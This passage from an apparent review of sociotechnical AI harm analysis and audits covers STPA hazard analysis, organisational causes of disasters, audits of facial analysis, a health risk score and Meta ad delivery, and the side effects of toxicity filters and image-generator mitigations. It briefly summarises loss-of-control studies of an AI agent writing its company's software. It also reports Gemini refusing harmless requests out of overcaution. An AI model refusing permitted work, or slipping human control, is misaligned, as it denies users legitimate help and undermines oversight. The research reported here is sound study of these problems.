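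*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) has a similar gap. It applies STPA to an image generator, an automatic insulin pump and a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The losses it lists for the sepsis program include damage to a doctor's reputation but not the distress that a false alarm causes parents. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on a meeting with the developers and a published paper.

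Rismani, Dobbe and Moon had to widen STPA's idea of a loss beyond injury and damage, and allow a component's role to vary. The sepsis program only advises doctors, for instance, but if a hospital requires them to follow its warnings, the program effectively controls them. The researchers also added scenarios in which an update or a new use changes what a system can do before anyone adjusts its safeguards.

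### Applications to frontier models

Researchers have since applied STPA to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) concluded that the method can find causes of harm that less structured analysis may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) used it to classify the ways people could lose control of an AI system, although its scheme does not yet fully cover systems of several AI agents.

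The most detailed of these studies, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), uses STPA and two related methods to analyse an imaginary company where an AI agent writes the company's own software. The company is based on developers' public documents. Most of the findings concern management. The documents describe many safeguards without identifying who keeps the underlying policies up to date, and they name someone who can expand the use of a model but nobody who can restrict it. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed either gap.

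Carlucci and colleagues could not confirm that any of their hazards occur in practice, because only the developers have the necessary data. They also acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They include only losses that matter to the developer's stakeholders and deliberately leave society's losses to a separate analysis. That keeps the work manageable, but the resulting account of harm comes from the developer's side and would fail the test of origin unless people outside the company helped to write it.

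Software can now do much of the tedious work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that lists every combination of controller, instruction and type of error, has a language model fill in the details, and leaves the judgement to an engineer. It comes with lists of common losses for cars, medicine, aviation and industry, but a team working on a companion chatbot would still have to ask teenagers what they could lose.

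### Organisations and disasters

Even a perfect list of hazards is useless if managers ignore it, and Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many disasters happen this way. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about cars, and AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of a model's performance. Kroll and colleagues argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe however well its model scores, and that safety depends on the organisation around it. They draw six lessons from past disasters.

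| Lesson | A disaster | A possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risks | Before the Challenger explosion, knowledge of the danger from cold was scattered across NASA and its contractors | Staff treat a benchmark result as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour other goals | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't stop a release |
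| Constant rushing uses up safety margins | The US Navy cut safety work from the overhaul of the submarine Scorpion, which was later lost | Companies sell trial versions as finished products |
| Bad news is unwelcome | Silicon Valley Bank's own test warned of losses if interest rates rose, so staff changed the test's assumptions | Managers sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts can form an unsafe system | At Chernobyl, parts that worked as designed interacted in ways nobody had foreseen | Companies rely on filters instead of governance |
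| Operators take the blame | After an automated Uber car killed someone, the safety driver faced a homicide charge | A "human in the loop" becomes liable for the system's errors |

The bank is a good example of a broken feedback loop. Its staff measured the danger correctly, but the bank responded by changing the measurement instead of reducing the danger. It collapsed about two and a half years later.

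These cases are persuasive evidence that a bad organisation can undermine good engineering, but weaker evidence that organisational changes prevent more harm than technical ones. Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster, and plenty of organisations rush and reward growth without a disaster. A better seal would also have prevented the Challenger explosion, although engineers had warned about the cold and the launch went ahead anyway. Perhaps the most defensible version of the argument is that the organisation decides whether anyone repairs a known fault.

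Kroll and colleagues also doubt that a company can simply install a safety culture. Appointing an official critic does little good if colleagues regard the criticism as a formality, and writing documents can become a ritual. They find a more promising model in the way large technology companies keep their websites running. Engineers and managers agree on an "error budget", an amount of failure they will tolerate. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the company delays new features. Managers can often overrule this, but doing so has some negative consequences for them.

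The chatbot company could do the same with its 200 test conversations by agreeing in advance to delay the release if a test fails. But a website's managers already want to avoid downtime because it costs money. The chatbot company's managers may have much less reason to delay a release for the sake of a few unhappy teenagers, and Kroll and colleagues accept that regulation may have to give them one.

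### Contested and gradual harms

Engineers developed STPA for cases like plane crashes, which everyone wants to prevent. But people often disagree about whether an AI system has done harm at all, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon point out. In the chatbot example, preventing one loss can cause the other. A rule that the company must tell a parent about every crisis would get help to some teenagers but expose others to a violent father. STPA can show this conflict, but not which loss matters more. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the losses, but people would argue about the ranking. Still, skipping the analysis doesn't remove the disagreement, and an engineer may then settle it alone by choosing a default setting.

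Slow harms are harder for the method to handle. A teenager might gradually stop seeing friends over two years of talking to the chatbot, even though no single reply is unsafe. Analysts could define a hazard as the chatbot being a user's main companion for months, and look for instructions that last too long, such as a daily reminder to come back. But the company controls only part of what happens, because school and family also matter. Harms spread across a society are harder still. Some practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed wondered how anyone could draw a control structure for ecological damage.

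These trials also haven't shown that the analysis reduced harm. The artists' workshops partly met the test of origin, but none of the studies reports that a team changed a product because of the analysis and then measured the effect on people. Safety engineering has a good record in aviation and medical devices, but its adoption there came with regulation and changes in how companies worked, so that record can't be credited to the methods alone.

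Researchers could test whether hazard analysis predicts social harms. Leveson and Thomas mention comparisons in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Analysts could likewise study the plans of an AI product without knowing about the harms that researchers have since documented. To test whether the analysis also protects people, the chatbot company could introduce its new crisis rules in one region a few months before another and compare how many users in crisis reach a counsellor in each.

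## Audits that led to repairs

An audit is a test of a system by people who did not build it. In three cases, the developer changed the system after an audit and somebody measured it again. None of the trials of hazard analysis went that far. The audits examined software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, a score that selects patients for extra medical care, and the way Facebook chooses who sees housing advertisements. The original findings date from 2018 and 2019, so they are a poor guide to how today's products perform.

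### Facial analysis

When Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT, face-detection software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) followed up on that experience in *Gender Shades* by testing commercial software that classifies people in photographs as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++.

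Buolamwini and Gebru could not rely on the usual test photographs, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the faces in one standard collection and 86.2% in another. Overall accuracy on such a collection can hide a serious fault. If 50 of 1,000 faces belong to darker-skinned women, software that misclassifies 17 of those women and nobody else is still 98.3% accurate. They therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared the results by gender and skin type. The products they tested misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

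All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and a smaller American company, Kairos.

| Company | Darker-skinned women misclassified, first audit | Darker-skinned women misclassified, second audit | All faces misclassified, second audit |
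|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

IBM had already retested its new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. A second, outside audit on the original photographs found a rate of 17.0%, nearly five times as high. Without that audit, IBM's repair would have looked almost as good as Microsoft's.

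The improvement may be somewhat smaller in ordinary use than on the test, because the test photographs came from public websites and the companies could have tuned their products to politicians' portraits. Amazon objected that guessing somebody's gender is a different task from recognising who they are, which is what the police use such software for. The objection is partly fair, because the audit showed that the products worked badly for darker-skinned women but did not measure how often the police would arrest the wrong person.

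The debate soon went beyond error rates. In June 2020, during the protests over a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and in 2021 extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said in 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law regulated it. In 2022, it said it would withdraw the features that guessed gender, age and emotion. Its gender classifier had been the most accurate of the five in the second audit, so the withdrawal lends some support to the objection that repairing a product assumes it should exist.

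The case passes the test of origin because the account of harm started with someone the software had failed. It also passes the test of uptake. It passes the check only for misclassification, since nobody measured how the errors affected people's lives. It is doubtful that the case passes the test of return. The re-audit probably strengthened the argument for the later withdrawals, but so did the protests and a long campaign against police surveillance.

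### Health-care risk scores

Many American hospitals offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, such as a nurse who arranges their appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to give patients a risk score and select those who score highest. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used score at a large teaching hospital. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

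The manufacturer had trained the software to predict what each patient's care would cost, as a substitute for how sick the patient was. Sick people usually need more treatment, but Black patients had more difficulty getting it, and their care cost about $1,800 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions.

Suppose two women have diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives two bus rides from the nearest clinic and often misses appointments, so her care costs $7,000. Software that ranks patients by predicted cost will rate the second woman as lower risk, even if its predictions are perfect, and she will be less likely to get a nurse who could help her reach the clinic.

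The usual checks would have missed this. The software did not use race as an input, and an engineer who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong, because at a given score the two groups went on to cost about the same. The fault was in the label, the quantity the software learned to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify it because they had the patients' scores, bills and medical records, whereas the auditors of facial analysis could see only the products' outputs.

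*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* contains three easily confused estimates of what a remedy might achieve. A simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the disparity disappeared, which raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the bias was, but no repaired algorithm produced the 46.5% figure.

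The researchers also trained their own models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

For the third estimate, the manufacturer worked with the researchers to repeat the original analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

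That is a large improvement for a change that required no new kind of model, but it may be slightly overstated. Patients who rarely see a doctor are likely to have undiagnosed conditions, so counting recorded conditions can still make people with poor access to care look healthier than they are.

The manufacturer's test also used past records. It showed which patients a revised score would rank higher, but the study reported no hospital that had adopted the score and no patient who had received extra care because of it. The 84% is a test result from 2019 and does not measure the care that Black patients receive today. The case passes the test of origin. It passes the tests of uptake and the check only within the trial, where the manufacturer changed the label and measured the effect on predictions. It does not pass the test of return, because the study ended before the result could change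 the manufacturer's next version or the researchers' account of the harm.

### How Facebook's advertisements became skewed

Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, but Facebook decides which of those people see it. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on advertisements to test whether Facebook's choices could favour some groups by themselves. They gave Facebook identical instructions for a series of housing advertisements. Some reached an audience that was about 51% Black, and others one that was more than 72% Black. The differences were even larger for jobs. Advertisements for lumber industry work reached audiences that were up to 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female.

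Part of the skew came from prices. Many advertisers compete to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions to show them ads. The same advertisement's audience was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one.

Facebook's predictions about who would be interested caused much of the remaining difference in who saw the advertisements. To show this, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Facebook still showed the two kinds of advertisement to different audiences. People could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images itself.

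Repairs came slowly after publication. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had already accused Facebook of housing discrimination, and according to Ali and colleagues, the company replied that there was "no evidence" against its delivery system. The Justice Department sued the company, by then called Meta, in June 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the department's summary of the case, Meta paid the maximum penalty of $115,054. It also stopped using a tool that directed housing advertisements to people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and it agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

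### The Variance Reduction System

The system compares two ratios for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advertisements that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions, or showings, of one particular advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios across all groups.

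Suppose women account for 55% of eligible impressions but only 40% of the impressions an ad for a flat receives. The difference is 15 percentage points for women and 15 for men, so the variance is (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15. Meta would have to move 15 of every 100 impressions from men to women to match the eligible audience.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers made its advertising system correct gaps in how often different groups see an advertisement. Meta auctions each advertising space on a person's screen, and the advertisement with the highest total of bid plus quality value wins. If an advertisement for a flat has a bid worth 10 cents and a quality value of 2 cents, it loses to a rival with a total of 15 cents. The system can multiply the bid by 1.3, raising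 it to 13 cents and bringing the two advertisements level. It can also lower a bid when the likely viewer belongs to a group that has seen the advertisement too often.

The part of the system that makes these choices works from a numerical summary of each user and a recent measurement of the variance, without receiving anyone's gender or race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas and adds random noise to protect privacy. Withholding gender and race from the part that makes the choices may matter legally, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a system that succeeds in this way has the same effect as one that uses them directly.

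In a two-week trial with a control group, Timmaraju and colleagues counted advertisements with a variance above 10%. Raising and lowering bids reduced the number of these advertisements by 76% for gender and 54% for race, while raising bids alone reduced it by 54% and 30%. Lowering bids therefore improved this measure considerably, although it does nothing directly for the people who had been missing out.

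In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, an announcement from January 2023, the department set out compliance targets and named a consulting firm, Guidehouse, to verify them. The firm's results for May to August 2024 appear in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). For housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, they were:

| Requirement | Share of advertisements that had to meet it | Share that did |
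|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and Guidehouse's calculations matched the company's exactly. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. It checked Meta's method on artificial data but did not run its own advertisements to see who received them.

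### Side effects of the repair

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of advertisements, giving each advertisement a budget of $20 and a run of 24 hours. The two versions in a pair were identical, except that the researchers declared one as a housing advertisement, which switched on the Variance Reduction System. They used advertisements for golf, hair products, education, insurance and finance because Meta may reject a real housing advertisement without the declaration.

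The system did reduce the skew. Variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and fell below 10% in every one with it. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible ratio and estimated it from the average results of the advertisements that used the system, which were almost bound to lie close to their own average. Better evidence comes from the hair-product advertisement, whose audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

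The repair also had drawbacks. Advertisements that used the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. With a fixed budget, these are largely the same effect. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw less of it than before. Researchers call this levelling down, because it reduces a disparity without benefiting the disadvantaged group. Housing advertisers pay higher prices, and home-seekers see fewer of their advertisements.

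Meta could cause all these side effects and still comply with the settlement. The targets are based on impressions, so if 100 men see an advertisement once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. They also give an advertisement with few impressions the same weight as one with many. Using a sample of political advertisements as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could leave out the largest 19%, which would account for 78.9% of all impressions, and still meet the 10% target for race. They found only that the rules would permit this, not that Meta had done it.

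Levelling down may also be avoidable. Imana and colleagues split $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For the same money, this generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. The trial was small and covered one state, but it gives strong reason to doubt that fairness required the higher cost.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, later used these results to write minimum standards that count people reached and rule out levelling down. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, adapted the split budget for a state agency whose Google advertisements for small-business support had gone disproportionately to men. The researchers included users to whom Google cannot assign a gender, because targeting only men and women would have excluded them. The adapted design reduced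 the skew at a lower cost than targeting everyone by gender.

This case comes closest of the three to a closed loop. Journalists, civil-rights auditors and academics described the harm, and Meta rebuilt part of its delivery system. The case passes the outside evaluation check for access to advertisements, although nobody measured whether more people found homes. It also passes on return, because the evaluation's results changed both the account of the harm and a later mitigation, though that mitigation was on Google. In 2026, Corpus and Koenecke still describe Meta's system as one that raises advertisers' costs without giving them meaningful control.

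Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, along with its targets and outside reviews. Meta's *Discriminatory Practices*, a page of its advertising policy, still requires advertisers in the United States to declare housing campaigns, and this declaration activates the system.

### What made the repairs possible

The facial analysis companies responded within months of an audit that named them, while Facebook's repair took more than three years and a lawsuit. Commercial interest probably explains much of the difference. Better performance on darker-skinned women lowered the companies' overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, which gave them a better product to sell. Facebook's skew came partly from the predictions and auctions that earn it money. Publicity is likely to work best when the company would like to advertise the repair.

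Obermeyer and colleagues got a response from the manufacturer without naming it in their paper. Their access to records allowed them to explain the fault and offer a remedy that the manufacturer could test on its own data. An engineer can see what to change after learning that software predicts the wrong quantity, but not after learning only that it fails darker-skinned women.

A measure that other people can repeat also helps. Raji and Buolamwini could show the gap between IBM's claim and its performance because they still had the original photographs. Imana and colleagues used only tools available to any advertiser, so others can repeat their test without asking Meta. The settlement's measure was repeatable too, but it led Meta to focus on ad impressions when the number of people reached mattered more.

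The best evidence on whether legal force matters comes from Meta's voluntary extension of its system to employment and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product advertisement as employment or credit, its audience was 55–60% Black, compared with 60–65% without the system and 43–44% when declared as housing. They tested only one advertisement on three audiences, so other explanations are possible, but the result suggests that Meta did considerably more where a court could check.

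The $115,054 can hardly have been the reason, since Meta took in that much revenue about every half a minute in 2022. The settlement had force because it set numerical targets, required regular reports and allowed a judge to settle disputes. Few developers face similar requirements. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) identified 15 civil enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination in the United States, in fields such as insurance, employment and housing.

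Publicity is easier to arrange than a lawsuit, but it often isn't enough to get a system repaired. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini wrote that it was still difficult to turn independent audits into corporate accountability. Their 2019 results showed that Amazon's and Kairos's systems still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women six months after the first audit was published, although both companies could have read it.

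### What a comparison group adds

It is unclear from the second facial analysis audit whether public naming caused the improvement. The three named companies improved, and the two others, Amazon and Kairos, performed worse than those three. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on those photographs before, so they might have improved as well. If, for example, Amazon had misclassified 45% of darker-skinned women a year earlier, it would have improved by about 14 percentage points without being named, and most of IBM's 18-point improvement might have happened anyway.

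An audit's effect is harder to judge without a comparison group. If a company's error rate falls from 30% to 10% after an audit, the audit may have caused the drop. But the company may also have already planned a new version, or the whole industry may have bought better training data that year.

The other two cases provide more evidence about the repair than about what prompted it. Meta's engineers compared advertisements with and without the new system during the same two weeks, so a general change in the advertising market can't explain the difference. The health-care manufacturer scored the same patients with both labels. Neither comparison shows whether the developer would have acted without the researchers or the lawsuit, or whether anyone's health or housing improved. To find out whether the patients' health improved, somebody would have to introduce the new score at some hospitals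 before others and then follow the people it selected.

Auditors could test the effect of naming companies in a similar way. They could measure ten companies' products, publish the results for five chosen at random, and send the other five their results privately. After six months, they would measure all ten again and publish everything. But customers of the five unnamed companies would keep using faulty products for those six months without warning, which would be hard to justify for software that police use to make arrests.

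## Experiments on mitigations and their side effects

Experimenters can train one model with a mitigation and an otherwise identical model without it, then test both on any material, including text about people the engineers did not consider. Auditors can rarely make this comparison for a company's product. Such experiments have repeatedly found side effects, often for the same groups that the mitigation was meant to protect.

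### Filtering toxic language

Around 2020, a typical language model continued whatever text it was given, and it could produce insults even after a polite opening. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, then trained three more on filtered copies of it. They filtered with Perspective API, a widely used tool that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The strictest filter deleted every document that scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the collection.

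The filter worked well on the usual measure of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each harmless opening and checked whether Perspective API rated at least one as toxic. It did for 44% of openings with the ordinary model and 17% with the most strictly filtered one. A second filter on the model's output reduced the figure to 1%. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic.

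The researchers looked for side effects by measuring loss, which shows how badly a model predicts real text. If a model gives the next word a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p. A probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.3, and 0.05 gives 3.0. The strictest filter raised the average loss by 0.17 on the least toxic documents, so the probability the model gave the correct word typically fell by about 16%.

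The damage was greater for text by or about minorities. The ordinary model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on sentences about the women. Among ethnic groups, loss increased most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the ordinary model had predicted best. The ordinary model was already much worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety more typical of white Americans, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

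In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern when they applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. One method, which steers the model away from toxic language as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

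Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the models' writing. The detoxified models were worse at staying on topic when the opening was in African American English. The crowdworkers saw only 50 openings in each dialect, but their judgements agree with the perplexity results.

Even loss may not reveal a serious side effect. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per word by more than −(ln ε)/n, where n is the length of the text. Suppose a filter blocks nine out of ten 100-word passages about female actors. The loss on those passages rises by at most (ln 10)/100, or about 0.02, which an engineer would probably ignore, although counting the passages would show that most of them were gone.

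### How the bias reached the models

Racial bias in toxic-language detection began with the people who labelled the examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2019 study in which models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when researchers told them the likely dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets.

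Words for identities cause a similar problem even when the labels are right. Suppose a classifier learns from 10,000 comments. The word "gay" appears in 500 of them, and 200 of those are abusive because people use the word as an insult. Of the other 9,500 comments, 475 are abusive. The rate of abuse is 40% with the word and 5% without it, so the classifier learns to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse. It may then give a high abuse score to "my gay uncle makes excellent soup". A filter that relies on the classifier removes harmless sentences like this along with the insults, which leaves fewer ordinary sentences about gay people in the language model's training data.

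After strong detoxification in the experiment by Welbl and colleagues, human raters judged most outputs with high toxicity scores to be harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's supposedly toxic outputs, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further would mainly have removed more harmless text, but an engineer who watched only the score would have seen steady progress.

Engineers can also repair the classifier. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training to penalise a classifier for relying on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false alarms on African American English, with little loss of accuracy in detecting hate speech. The repair depended on an earlier description of the problem with the labels.

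### What replaced the early filters

Developers now rely much more on post-training, which is further training on examples and ratings of good answers after a model has learned from web text, but they still filter their data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that several recent ones mention toxicity classifiers or lists of banned words. Others say only that the developer filtered according to its own policies, or don't mention filtering, so outsiders can't check who was filtered out.

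Stranisci and Hardmeier then tried seven filters on a sample of the web. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Filters for writing quality removed far more text, and one cut 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. In their figures, the group affected most depends on the filter, although they conclude that filtering affects women most.

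Filtering can also make a later safeguard less effective. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the same clean text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the total. Without steering, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activity, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none. Training on plenty of abuse seems to make a model represent it more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. The models had only about one billion parameters, so the best proportion for a modern chatbot could be quite different.

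Many chatbot developers add a guardrail, a separate model that checks users' messages and the chatbot's answers. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guardrails and four older filters on sentences from the web. Four of the seven flagged mentions of transgender people considerably more often than mentions of cisgender (non-transgender) people.

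| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The comparison covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so these rates are not typical of the web. One of the other filters, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often. Two students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept about 90% of those the systems flagged, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the guardrails' true error rate is probably lower. Still, the table suggests that newer systems have inherited the bias that researchers described in 2021.

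### Filtered images and missing women

OpenAI found the same kind of side effect in image generation in 2022, while preparing its image generator DALL·E 2. Its engineers removed violent and sexual images from the training data. To test the filter, they trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material. But when the engineers asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced mostly men and the filtered model produced almost only men.

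The engineers suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the filter might also be biased. They counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 48% of their combined uses. The change in pictures of chief executives was much more obvious, so it makes sense to test particular prompts as well as averages.

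To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To set the actual weights, the engineers trained a classifier to estimate the probabilities that an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and divided the first by the second. An image with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets a weight of 4.

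After reweighting, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the original data and "man" 1% more frequent. The retrained model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that revealed the problem. But the engineers were trying to undo only the bias the filter had added, so a model that matched the unfiltered one perfectly would still draw mostly male chief executives. Reweighting also can't bring back deleted pictures. If only a few photographs of women at the beach survive the filter, the model is trained on those few more often.

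OpenAI also removed near-duplicate images from the training data because models tended to reproduce them, which could expose private photographs. This deleted almost a quarter of the dataset. The resulting model reproduced no training images in a test of 50,000 prompts and, as a side effect, human evaluators slightly preferred it. OpenAI published word counts for the violence and sex filters but not for this step, so the effect of removing duplicates on who appears in the pictures is unknown.

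OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company later loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the bias against women. In an early trial, the people in the images were mainly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT rewrite vague requests to describe a wider range of people. The rewriting caused new problems, such as adding people to scenes where the user had not asked for any.

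Over these two versions, OpenAI changed its engineering, measured the result and used it to choose the next mitigation, so the work passes the tests of uptake, check and return. The check covers only the content of the pictures, since OpenAI did not measure their effect on people who saw them. Origin is harder to judge, because early users reported some of the biased images but OpenAI's own engineers discovered how the filter had affected the representation of women.

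### The Gemini suspension

In February 2024, Google launched an image generator in its Gemini chatbot. Users who asked for pictures of historical figures got results such as racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War and female popes. Within three weeks of the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*.

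*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives Google's explanation of the failure. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably wants players of more than one ethnicity. It had not accounted for requests where a range would be wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google relaunched the feature in late August with a new model, Imagen 3, according to LBC's *Google updates AI image generation tools following inaccuracy incident* (2024).

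The account of harm behind the tuning was sound but incomplete. Image generators do leave people out, but the account did not specify when showing a range of people would itself mislead. OpenAI had used a similar measure in DALL·E 2, applying it only when a request, such as "firefighter", specified neither race nor gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, the measure made users 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Raghavan's explanation includes no measurements, so nobody outside Google can tell how often the tuning helped or went wrong.

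Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, could not test Gemini because of the suspension, so they recreated the problem in other models. They asked for pictures of people who took part in historical events, with and without an instruction to show diverse racial groups. They then compared the faces with what Wikipedia indicated about the participants. The results for DALL·E 3 were:

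| Request | Accuracy about which racial groups took part | Average number of extra groups shown |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Instruction to show diverse groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same instruction, plus retrieved historical facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |

When given the facts, DALL·E 3 was more accurate than it had been without a request for diversity. The race results are safer to rely on than the gender results, because the gender figures for one instruction are identical for both models tested, which looks like a copying error.

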